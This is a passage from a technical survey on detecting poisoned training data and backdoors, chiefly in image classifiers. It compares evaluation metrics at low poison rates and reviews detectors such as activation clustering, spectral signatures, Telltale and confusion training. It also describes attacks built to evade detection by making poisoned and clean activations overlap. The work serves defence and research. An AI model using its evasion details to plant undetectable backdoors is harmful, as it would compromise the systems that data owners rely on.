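An AUROC of 0.95 means a random poisoned sample outranks a random clean one 95% of the time. Detectors with this AUROC can have very different precisions, even though it would count as a strong result in most detection papers.

Suppose 50 images in a set of 50,000 are poisoned. In one ranking, 5% of the clean images score above all the poisoned images and the rest score below them. AUROC is 0.95, but the detector has to flag about 2,500 clean images before it reaches any poisoned ones, so its precision never exceeds 2%. In another ranking, 45 poisoned images score above every clean image, and the other five are scattered at random among the clean ones. AUROC is again 0.95, but the detector can find 45 of the 50 poisoned images with no false positives.

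A more typical case lies between these extremes. If the clean and poisoned scores both follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.95 means the centres of the curves are 2.33 standard deviations apart. The table shows the results that three thresholds would then give on the same 50,000 images.

| Recall | False positive rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
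| 95% | 25% | 48 | 12,400 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1% | 25 | 500 | 4.8% |
| 22% | 0.1% | 11 | 50 | 18% |

To find even half the poison, the owner has to accept a precision of 4.8%. AUROC doesn't show this because it weights all false positive rates from 0% to 100% equally. At low poison rates, almost every useful threshold has a false positive rate below 1%. That region is only 1% of the ROC plot's area, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to a detector's AUROC.

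In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8 but different scores at the top of the ranking. Their score distributions imply that, at a 1% false positive rate, one classifier would find 32% of the positives and the other only 4%. If poison made up 0.1% of the data, these rates would give precisions of 3.1% and 0.4%.

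They also tested five programs that search for a type of gene, on a set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, or 0.8%. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.054. Another had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but about twice the area, 0.106. Someone choosing between these two by AUROC would have picked the one worse at placing real genes near the top.

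The same gap between AUROC and average precision appears in poisoned data. In one of Tamang's runs on small chest X-rays with 5% poison, the scoring method had an AUROC of 0.941, which the software labeled "excellent", but an average precision of 0.312. When the method flagged as many images as were poisoned, its precision and recall were both 31%, since the two are always equal at that number of flags.

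### Which measure to use

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend the precision-recall curve when one class is much rarer than the other. In their simulations, increasing the number of negatives from 1,000 to 10,000 left the ROC curve unchanged. But at a threshold that found 500 of the 1,000 positives, false positives rose from 160 to 1,600 and precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. Of the 33 studies they reviewed that had tested classifiers on unbalanced biological data, 22 used ROC curves or AUROC and only four used precision-recall curves.

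McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that AUPRC is better than AUROC for comparing models on unbalanced data. They found 424 papers that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the two measures weight mistakes differently, and that the choice between them should depend on the purpose rather than on how rare the positives are.

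They prove that correcting any mistake between neighbours in a ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, wherever it occurs, while AUPRC rises more for a correction near the top. In a dataset with a single poisoned sample, moving that sample from position 2 to position 1 raises average precision from 0.5 to 1, but moving it from position 1,001 to position 1,000 raises it by about a millionth. Both moves raise AUROC equally.

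They recommend AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses, such as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, and AUROC when misses do more harm or nobody yet knows how people will use the model. They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In simulations with two groups, where 5% and 1% of the samples were positive, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking in the 5% group, and in one version it worsened the ranking in the 1% group. A developer who tuned a detector by AUPRC on data from two sources could likewise improve it on the more heavily poisoned source and neglect the other.

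The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly address what a reader will conclude from a score, and McDermott and colleagues address which score to use when choosing between two models. When poison is below 1%, an owner who will inspect a limited number of samples needs a good ranking near the top, which favours average precision. If missed poison would do serious harm, McDermott and colleagues' advice favours AUROC. But AUROC also rises with improvements at thresholds that would flag half the clean data, and few owners would ever use those thresholds.

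Average precision changes with the poison rate, so scores from a test with 5% poison and a test with 0.1% are not comparable. Abbasi and colleagues correct for this using a method from Siblini and colleagues. They calculate precision at each threshold from the recall, the false positive rate and a chosen base rate, then average those values. This makes tests with different shares of positives comparable, provided that the error rates do not depend on the share.

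F1 also changes with the poison rate, and it weights precision and recall equally. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the detector in the first table has 95% recall and 8.7% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.16. A detector with 8.7% recall and 95% precision would have the same F1 but would leave most of the poison in the data. The detector in the table would remove nearly all of the poison, along with many clean samples.

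Reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids most of these problems, since a reader can put both numbers into the formula with any poison rate. But the fixed rate must be low enough, because at a 1% false positive rate and a 0.1% poison rate, even perfect recall gives a precision of only 9.1%. Papers on rare poison should therefore also report recall at false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, if the test set contains enough clean samples to measure them.

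### Tests with equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples

Many researchers test detectors on a balanced set, where half the samples are poisoned. This measures recall and a moderate false positive rate efficiently, but it inflates precision. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99% on a balanced set and 8.7% at a poison rate of 0.1%. Average precision is inflated too, since random ranking scores about 0.5 on a balanced set.

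A reader can adjust the published precision to the real poison rate, p, without knowing the recall. On a balanced set, the ratio of correct to wrong flags equals TPR / FPR, so a precision of 90% means a ratio of 9. Multiplying this ratio by p / (1 − p) gives the ratio at the real poison rate.

| Precision on a balanced test | TPR / FPR | Precision at 1% poison | Precision at 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
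| 90% | 9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 91% | 50% |

If the published precision is 100%, the ratio is infinite and the correction is uninformative. The detector flagged no clean samples in the test, but the test had only 500 clean samples, so the false positive rate could easily be 0.1%.

The same problem affects evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven of these evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that mixed both classes. None of the evaluations varied that share. In their own tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6% at a 2% attack rate. At a 0.1% attack rate, its calculated precision is 0.4%.

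*PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset for detecting fraudulent websites, has a better design. Its ordinary test set is 46% fraudulent, but it also includes benchmarks with base rates from 0.05% to 5%, and every model tested did worse as the rate fell. Since defenders seldom know the true rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of rates and stating the assumed rates. For poisoned samples, the previous section gives such a range.

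### Tests on clean data

Several measures are undefined when a dataset contains no poison. Recall becomes zero divided by zero. AUROC cannot be computed because it compares poisoned samples with clean ones, and average precision cannot be computed because it averages over poisoned samples.

Precision is a poor measure on clean data because every flagged sample is a false positive. Precision is 0% whether the detector flags one sample or 5,000, and it is undefined if the detector flags none, which is the ideal result. The false positive rate is always defined and distinguishes these cases.

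Tamang's tests on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 show why undefined precision should be distinguished from 0%. He trained five models that differed only in their random seeds, then applied activation clustering, the two-cluster method from the first section. It was set to flag the smaller cluster only if it was small enough. The method flagged nothing with three of the models, but with the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 clean images, for reasons he could not explain. A rule that required a second method to agree had undefined precision in the first three cases and 0% in the other two. Averaging only the defined values would give 0% and hide the three cases where the rule correctly flagged nothing.

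Precision can be undefined on poisoned data as well. At a poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, activation clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images with any of the five models, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. Recall was therefore 0%, and precision was undefined. Half the images in the target class were poisoned at that rate, and Tamang suggests that neither group was small enough for the method to flag. A script that set precision to 100% because the detector had made no wrong flags would give a perfect score to a detector that found no poison. Testers should leave such values blank and report the number of flagged images beside them.

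## Image-classifier detectors that need no trusted clean data

A defender with no clean reference set can still train a classifier on the suspect data and look for samples that it treats differently from others with the same label. The two best-known methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, date from 2018. Researchers now use them mainly as baselines. According to Tamang, researchers who present new attacks routinely run both to see whether either detects the attack. Their inventors did not test either method at a poison rate as low as 0.1%.

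### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for the difference in activations between samples that a network recognises by their content and samples that it recognises by the trigger. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training sample through the network and save the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
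3. Group the samples by class and compress each sample's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places samples with similar activations together.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

If aᵢ is the compressed activation vector of sample i, and m₁ and m₂ are the means of clusters C₁ and C₂, k-means looks for the split that minimises

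Σ(i in C₁) ‖aᵢ − m₁‖² + Σ(i in C₂) ‖aᵢ − m₂‖².

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the result depends heavily on step 5. The test that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the two clusters. In these experiments, poisoned classes split into one large and one small cluster, while clean classes split more evenly, though sometimes as unevenly as 70 to 30. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The score is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b) over all samples in the class, where a is a sample's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the other cluster. Clean classes scored up to 0.11 and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09.

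The test that Chen and colleagues judged best requires training a new network without the suspect cluster, then using it to classify the removed samples. If the network assigns more of them to some other class than to their given label, the cluster counts as poisoned. They also suggest showing the owner a mosaic of each cluster's images, so the owner can check them at a glance instead of inspecting hundreds separately.

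The lowest rate they tested was 10% of a class. When they poisoned 10% of every class in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their clusters matched the poison with an F1 of 0.9996, compared with 0.158 for clustering the raw pixels. When they poisoned 10% of the negative reviews in a film-review dataset, they found every poisoned sample with no false positives. On traffic signs they went no lower than 15% because they could not install a backdoor with 10% or less. The 50 patched images in the CIFAR-10 example make up only 1% of their class, and a later section explains why k-means can miss such a small group.

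### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each sample a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. They also trained a network on the untrusted data and handled one class at a time. Let R(xᵢ) be the activations of sample i in a class of n samples. The method first subtracts the class mean:

cᵢ = R(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ R(xⱼ).

It then finds v, the direction in which these centred activations vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the cᵢ. The score is the squared length of each sample's projection onto v:

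score = (cᵢ · v)².

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, the class mean is (2, 1), and v is (0.6, 0.8). An image with activations (3, 1) becomes (1, 0) after centring, so its projection is 0.6 and its score is 0.36. An image at (5, 5) becomes (3, 4), with a projection of 5 and a score of 25. If the variation along v comes from the poison, the poisoned images get the high scores.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the squared distance between the poisoned and clean means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The required distance therefore grows as poison gets rarer. In one of their experiments, adding mislabelled planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. The method could not find the poison from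 raw pixels.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 250 or 500 added images. Adding 250 gives a poison rate of about 0.5% and a within-class rate of about 5%. Across 18 runs with 250 poisoned images, the results depended on how well the network had learned the trigger. In the 12 runs where the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time, the method missed at most one poisoned image. In the other six, where the attack succeeded less than 90% of the time, the method missed between 1 and 57. It missed 57 in the run with the weakest backdoor, which had a success rate of 74%.

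This high recall came with many false positives. The method takes an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removes 1.5 times that many from every class, because it does not know which class is the target. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in all. Even if these include all 250 poisoned images, precision is 6.7% and the false positive rate is 7%. With 50 poisoned images, precision can still reach 6.7% if the limit is lowered to 50, but at most 1.3% if it stays at 250. With 1,000 classes, precision could not exceed 0.07% even with the right limit.

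Whether low precision matters depends on what the owner does with the flagged images. Tran and colleagues deleted them and retrained, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. An owner who wanted to inspect the flagged images would have had to look at 15 for each poisoned one.

### SPECTRE

Natural variation within a class can be larger than the variation due to poison. Photographs of airplanes may differ mostly in whether the background is sky or runway, in which case v follows the background and the scores say little about poison. SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to remove the natural variation first. It estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the clean samples with robust statistics, methods that a small share of outliers can't distort much. It then whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that the clean samples vary equally in every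 direction:

zᵢ = Σ^(−1/2) (R(xᵢ) − μ).

If the whitened data still vary more than expected in some direction, the poison is probably the cause. Suppose the background produces a variance of 100 in one direction. In another direction, the clean variance is 1, and poison has shifted 5% of the samples by 5 units. The poison raises the variance there to about 2.2, far below 100, so the original spectral method would select the background direction. Whitening reduces the variance in the background direction to about 1 but leaves it at about 2.2 in the poisoned direction, which now has the largest variance.

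*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that SPECTRE and spectral signatures both need the poison rate to set how many samples to remove. It also classes SPECTRE among the methods that need clean data, although SPECTRE uses robust estimation, which is a way to avoid that need.

SPECTRE's results vary between datasets. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied it to distilled data, where a few synthetic images stand in for a whole training set. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean samples on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third dataset never exceeded 50%, even though the paper limited the search to the target class. Distilled images differ a great deal from photographs, so the next section's comparison of nine detectors on ordinary images is better evidence.

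### A 2026 test of both older methods

In a September 2026 preprint, Tamang tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and a combination of the two on CIFAR-10 and a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays in two classes. He poisoned images by putting a white square in the corner and changing the label to the target class. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Within-class rate | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Clustering recall | Combined AUROC |
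|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |

The cut-off on cluster size probably explains why clustering recall on CIFAR-10 falls from 96% to zero. Tamang flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of the class. If the clusters separate poisoned samples from clean ones, the smaller cluster holds 33% of the class at a 5% poison rate, just under the limit, and is well over the limit at 10%. He did not inspect the clusters, so he calls this explanation consistent with the evidence rather than proven.

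He does not explain the fall in the spectral AUROC, but the scoring formula may explain it. If poison is a share w of the class and its mean lies a distance D from the clean mean, the class mean lies wD from the clean mean and (1 − w)D from the poisoned mean. Typical scores are then (wD)² for clean samples and ((1 − w)D)² for poisoned ones. A poisoned image scores about 100 times as high as a clean one when w is 9%, four times as high when w is 33%, and the same when w is 50%. The last case corresponds to a 10% poison rate, where the formula therefore predicts an AUROC close to chance.

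The same failure could occur at a much lower poison rate in a dataset with more classes. On ImageNet, the within-class rate reaches 50% at a poison rate of 0.1% and would exceed the 35% cut-off at about 0.05%.

Part of the fall in AUROC comes from how Tamang compared classes. He replaced each score with its percentile rank within its class, which makes the highest-scoring images of a clean class look as suspicious as those of the poisoned class. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect ranking within the target class would then give an AUROC of only 0.959 at a 1% poison rate, 0.851 at 5% and 0.778 at 10%. The conversion therefore explains much of the fall from 0.934 at 1% to 0.811 at 5%, but the further fall to 0.545 at 10% is mostly a failure of the method itself. On the X-rays, the highest possible AUROCs at the same rates are 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900, almost exactly what he measured, so the method ranked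 the target class nearly perfectly at all three.

The conversion also explains the 31% precision in the X-ray run from the previous section. Flagging as many images as were poisoned meant taking about the top 5% of each of the two classes, so only about 72 of the 235 flagged images came from the target class. On CIFAR-10 with 0.1% poison, taking the top 1% of every class would give a precision of at most 10%.

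Combining the methods helped when clustering worked. The combined score weights the spectral percentile and the clustering flag equally, so it was no better than the spectral score when clustering flagged nothing. Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flagged an image only if it was in a flagged cluster and in the top 10% of its class by spectral score. In the same X-ray run, clustering alone had perfect precision and recall. The stricter rule reduced recall to 62% because the top 10% of the target class held only 145 images, too few to include all 235 poisoned ones.

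These experiments used a small network that reached only about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The lowest poison rate tested was 1%, which on CIFAR-10 is still a within-class rate of 9%, close to the lowest rate in the original clustering paper.

### The separability assumption

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume that poisoned and clean samples with the same label have clearly different activations, a property called latent separability. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, because the task is otherwise ill-defined. It notes that defences based on latent separability work against a broad range of attacks, but that an attacker who knows about them can design poison that violates the assumption.

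Qi, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* that a diverse set of existing attacks leaves poisoned and clean samples with separable activations, then designed attacks that make the activations overlap. These attacks weaken the link between trigger and target label during training, partly by including triggered images with correct labels.

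Gao and colleagues reproduced one of these attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, a poison rate of 0.3%, and another 150 triggered images that kept their correct labels. They report that this type of attack had already evaded activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. The evasion comes with a weaker backdoor, which succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 97% for an ordinary patch at a 0.5% poison rate on a different network.

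An attack can also break the assumption without being designed to evade these detectors. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activations separated poorly on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a single altered pixel. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a clean-label attack, with 100 poisoned images among the 800 in the target class. The experimenters gave the detector the target class and let it flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most class pairs and almost half in the best case. Random flagging would have found about 17 of the 100, so in most cases the detector rated the poisoned images as more normal than the clean ones.

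That test had a within-class poison rate of 12.5%, higher than most rates at which the method had succeeded. A high rate therefore does not guarantee separation, so a tester should try more than one type of attack at each rate.

### Telltale

Gao and colleagues looked for poisoned samples by tracking each sample's loss during training instead of its activations. They reasoned that a network learns ordinary and triggered images as two different tasks, so their losses should change differently. Simple rules on the loss do not work, because poisoned samples have lower loss than clean ones under some attacks and higher loss under others. Their detector, Telltale, compares the pattern of small fluctuations in each sample's loss late in training.

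In Telltale, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data and records every sample's loss after each epoch (one pass through the training set). The defender then discards the epochs before the network converged, because later losses separate the samples better. One experiment with 120 epochs kept only those from the 93rd onwards. A second network compresses what remains of each sample's record into a shorter series z(0), …, z(T − 1), which removes some of the noise.

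Next, a Fourier transform expresses the series as a sum of waves:

F(k) = Σₜ z(t) · e^(−2πjkt/T),

where j is the square root of −1. The size of F(k) gives the strength of the wave that repeats k times over the series, and its angle gives the wave's starting point. Telltale uses both. Finally it applies DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that builds clusters from points with enough close neighbours and treats isolated points as outliers. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN can return a single cluster, which is the right answer for a clean dataset. When Gao and colleagues used k-means instead, it wrongly flagged 51% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

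According to the paper's summary, Telltale always detected at least 95.52% of the poisoned samples, with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, these figures give a precision of 13.6%. On CIFAR-10, Telltale would flag about 48 of the 50 poisoned images, along with about 305 clean ones.

The tests covered poison rates from 0.05% to 5%. The table shows the main results on CIFAR-10, with precision calculated from the reported recall and false positive rate.

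| Attack | Poison rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at that rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 99.45% | 0.17% | 97% | 37% |
| Patch | 3% | 99.13% | 0.18% | 94% | 36% |
| Patch | 1% | 99.02% | 0.21% | 83% | 32% |
| Patch | 0.5% | 98.30% | 0.22% | 69% | 31% |
| Attack designed to break separability | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% | 13% | 5% |
| Narcissus, a clean-label attack | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% | 7% | 14% |
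| None | 0% | Undefined | 1.24% | 0% | – |

Several of these results fall outside the limits in the summary. The false positive rate was 1.24% on clean data, or about 620 images, and 1.97% against the attack designed to break separability. Recall on a set of spoken digits was 94.65%, slightly below the stated minimum.

The false positive rate rises as the patch attack becomes rarer, and it is higher still with no poison. If a network trained on 0.1% poison behaves more like one trained on clean data, the 1.24% rate is the better estimate, and precision would be about 7%. Gao and colleagues did not test a patch attack at 0.1%, so the real figure is unknown. The false positive rate also varies by dataset. On TinyImageNet it was 0.07% against a patch attack, which would give a precision of 58% at 0.1% poison if the false positive rate stayed the same.

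At the lowest poison rate, 0.05% of CIFAR-10, only 25 images are poisoned, so each additional image detected raises recall by four percentage points. The 96% in the table corresponds to detecting 24 of the 25. The paper also gives 95.52% for the same experiment, which could be an average over several runs but not the result of a single run.

Telltale found most of the poisoned samples at rates where the older methods have no published results from their inventors. It also missed few samples with hard-to-see triggers, and those it missed were often harmless. With warped images at a 5% poison rate, it missed 67 poisoned samples, but the backdoored network did not give 40 of them the attacker's label. Counting such samples as misses slightly understates recall for an owner who mainly wants to prevent a backdoor.

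### Tracing a misclassified input with AME

After catching a suspicious error, a defender can look for the training samples that caused it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, did this by training many networks on random subsets of the data. If networks trained with a certain image are more likely to repeat the error, that image probably contributed to it.

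They call the quantity they estimate the average marginal effect, or AME. Let S be a random subset of the training data without sample n, and let U(S) be the score that a network trained on S gives to the wrong label. Then

AMEₙ = average of [U(S with n added) − U(S)],

where the average runs over subsets of different sizes. The range of sizes matters because a backdoor can survive the loss of much of the data. In one experiment, removing half the training set at random had no effect on the error, so removing a single image from the full set would have shown nothing.

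Measuring every sample separately would take far too many training runs, so Lin and colleagues estimated all the effects together. For each network m they recorded yₘ, its score for the wrong label, and a number xₘₙ for each sample n, positive if the network had trained on the sample and negative if not. They then used lasso regression, which chooses the coefficients βₙ to minimise

Σₘ (yₘ − Σₙ βₙ xₘₙ)² + λ Σₙ |βₙ|.

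The final term, weighted by λ, pushes most coefficients to zero. The method therefore assumes that only a few samples caused the error, which suits rare poison. The number of networks it needs grows linearly with the number of influential samples, but only logarithmically with the size of the training set.

To limit false positives, the method pairs each real sample with a dummy called a knockoff. It randomly marks knockoffs as present or absent in the same way as real samples but never adds them to the training data, so any apparent effect of a knockoff must be due to chance. The method flags a real sample only if its coefficient exceeds its knockoff's by a certain margin, which it sets by counting how often knockoffs' coefficients exceed those of their real samples by the same amount.

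Lin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images among 49,970 (0.04%) and with 50 among 50,000 (0.1%). They trained each network either from scratch or by fine-tuning the main model on the subset. The numbers of networks in the table come from their formula.

| Poisoned images | Training | Networks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | From scratch | About 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
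| 20 | From the main model | About 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| 50 | From scratch | About 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| 50 | From the main model | About 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |

With 20 poisoned images, the method trained from scratch found about 12 on average and flagged fewer than one clean image. Its false positive rate was about 0.001%, far below Telltale's. The figures are averages over several triggered test images, and precision excludes cases where the method flagged nothing.

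The comparison with Telltale is not quite fair, because AME starts with a triggered input and Telltale has to search without one. Most misclassified images an owner sees are ordinary mistakes, and Lin and colleagues show that AME can trace those to clean training images too. If one in ten investigated errors came from a trigger, and each investigation flagged a similar number of samples, less than 10% of the flags would be poisoned.

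The other obstacle is computation, since even the least demanding of these tests took about 2,500 training runs. Grouping the data by source can reduce the computation needed. Lin and colleagues grouped about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 5,025 sources by web address. Five of these sources supplied a total of 100 poisoned images. Using about 740 networks, each starting from the main model, they identified poisoned sources with 100% precision and 78% recall. An owner could then remove or inspect everything from those sources. The method would work less well if an attacker spread the same 100 images over 100 addresses, because the number of networks it needs grows with the number of poisoned sources.

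## Image-classifier detectors that need trusted clean data

The detectors in the previous section had to learn what clean images look like from data that included the poison. A set of trusted clean images makes this easier because the detector can compare suspect images with it. But at poison rates below 1%, most of the detectors in this section still flag more clean images than poisoned ones, and some attacks reduce several of them to chance.

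### SCAn, Beatrix, ASSET, AGPD and PSBD

SCAn (2021) treats an image's activations as the sum of a class average and a variation due to things like pose and lighting. It assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class, so a small set of clean images is enough to estimate it. SCAn then checks whether each class's activations are better fit by one average or two. If two fit much better, the class probably contains two groups of images, and SCAn flags one of them.

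Beatrix (2023) checks which activations are high together. Suppose two activations each range from 0 to 5 in clean airplane images, but one is always low when the other is high, and their product stays around 5. If both equal 4 in another image, neither value is unusual alone, but their product is 16. Beatrix computes such products for many pairs of activations, forming a Gram matrix, and flags images whose products are far from those of clean images in the same class.

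ASSET (2023) trains a model to have a low loss on the clean reference images and a high loss on the suspect dataset. These goals roughly cancel out for clean images in the suspect dataset because they resemble the references, but the loss rises on poisoned images, which don't. An inner loop picks out the most suspicious images in each batch so that training concentrates on them.

AGPD (2025) uses gradients, which give the direction an image's activations would have to move to alter the model's output. These directions are similar within a clean class but vary more in the target class, because the model responds to content in some images and to the trigger in others. AGPD selects classes whose directions vary unusually widely, then flags the images in them whose directions differ most from those of clean images.

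PSBD (2025) switches off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. Predictions for clean images tend to shift towards other classes, while a strong trigger keeps the prediction stable. PSBD therefore flags the images whose predictions change least, and uses clean images to determine how much change is normal.

### How confusion training works

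Qi and colleagues criticise detectors that train a network normally and hope it will treat poisoned samples differently, because the difference may be weak or an attacker may suppress it. Their method, confusion training, trains the network so that it can no longer fit clean images but can still fit poisoned ones.

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so it learns both the classes and any backdoor. Training then continues for 6,000 steps. Each step combines a batch of suspect images, with their given labels, and a batch of clean reference images with random wrong labels. The loss is

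[loss on suspect images + (λ − 1) × loss on mislabelled clean images] / λ.

With λ = 20, the mislabelled images carry 95% of the weight. In the CIFAR-10 example from the first section, they break the link between wings and the label "airplane". None of them contains the patch, so the link between the patch and "airplane" remains. The network then misclassifies most real airplanes but still labels a patched frog "airplane". The detector therefore flags images for which the network still predicts the given label.

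The wrong labels change at every step. If they stayed the same, the network could memorise them along with the suspect images, and the detector would flag the whole dataset. Excluding the correct label also makes the network worse than random guessing on clean images, so on CIFAR-10 its predictions should match the labels of fewer than one in ten of them. The owner doesn't need to label the reference images, because the network from the first stage can do so accurately enough.

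Qi and colleagues run the procedure for six rounds to deal with rare poison. After each of the first five rounds, they rank the whole dataset by loss and start the next round with only the lowest-loss images. The share they keep falls from 1/2 to 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 and finally 1/100. On CIFAR-10, the last round starts with 500 images. If the dataset had 0.1% poison and these 500 include all 50 poisoned images, the poison rate has risen to 10%, which makes the backdoor much easier to learn.

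A final test identifies the target class. It splits each class into images that the network still fits and images that it doesn't, then checks whether two bell curves describe their activations better than one. The detector flags images only in classes where two curves are clearly better. The whole procedure took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, compared with 77 minutes for spectral signatures.

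### Results of confusion training

Qi and colleagues tried to use the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked well. For eight attacks on CIFAR-10, that was 0.3%, or 150 images. The table shows averages over three runs with 2,000 clean reference images. Its precision figures are calculated from the reported rates. The last three attacks include triggered images with correct labels, as does the attack in the previous section that was designed to break separability.

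| Attack | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | SCAn recall | Activation clustering recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 1.0% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend (faint image over the whole picture) | 100% | 1.6% | 16% | 93.1% | 65.6% |
| Trojan (another fixed trigger) | 100% | 1.8% | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| Clean-label attack | 100% | 0.7% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Dynamic (different trigger for each image) | 99.8% | 1.4% | 18% | 96.0% | 0% |
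| TaCT | 100% | 1.5% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Adap-Patch | 96.0% | 2.8% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 3.5% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Confusion training was the only one of these three detectors to find most of the poison from every attack. But even against the simple patch, it flagged about 500 clean images along with the 150 poisoned ones. SCAn was more precise against Blend and Dynamic, where its reported false positive rate was zero. Allowing for rounding, it flagged at most about 25 clean images, so its precision was at least 85%. However, SCAn misses three of the attacks completely, and an owner can't know in advance whether the attacker has used one of them.

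Qi and colleagues also tested most of the attacks at 0.1%. Recall stayed close to 100% against most of them and dropped slightly against four, including Dynamic, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. They chart these results but give no exact figures in the text. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the method flagged 2.2% of the images. With the same false positive rate at 0.1% poison, even perfect recall would give a precision of 4.4%, because the method would flag about 1,100 clean images along with the 50 poisoned ones.

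Precision also depends on the number of clean reference images. With 250 instead of 2,000, the method still found all the images poisoned with the simple patch, but its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 14.4%, lowering precision from 23% to 2%. Against Adap-Blend, it flagged more than 10,000 clean images (21.4%). Networks retrained on the remaining data still reached more than 91% accuracy.

On ImageNet, with 1% poison and 5,000 reference images, recall was at least 99.5% and the false positive rate was about 0.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied dataset is harder for the confused network to memorise. If both rates held at 0.1% poison, precision would be about 50%, but they tested ImageNet only at 1%.

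The results also depend on the network. Two of the four networks they tried gave stable results, while the other two often failed, apparently because those were harder to train. An attacker could also reduce recall by choosing a trigger that looks natural. When Qi and colleagues used image rotation as the trigger at a 1% poison rate, recall fell to 83.6%.

### How SCR works

Like SPECTRE, SCR tries to remove the natural variation within a class, but it does so separately for each image. The owner supplies 30 clean reference images per class and trains a network on the suspect data. SCR then tries to reproduce a suspect image's activations, h, as a weighted average of the activations r₁, …, r₃₀ of the reference images with the same label. It chooses the weights aⱼ to minimise

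‖h − Σⱼ aⱼrⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ²,

where no weight can be negative and the weights add up to 1. The term with λ discourages the method from relying on only a few references. The difference between h and the weighted average is the residual, the part that clean images cannot explain.

Suppose there are only two reference images, with activations (0, 0) and (4, 0), and two poisoned images, with activations (1, 3) and (3, 3). Without the λ term, the best weighted averages are (1, 0) and (3, 0), so both poisoned images have the residual (0, 3). Subtracting the class average, (2, 0), would leave (−1, 3) and (1, 3), which still contain some natural variation.

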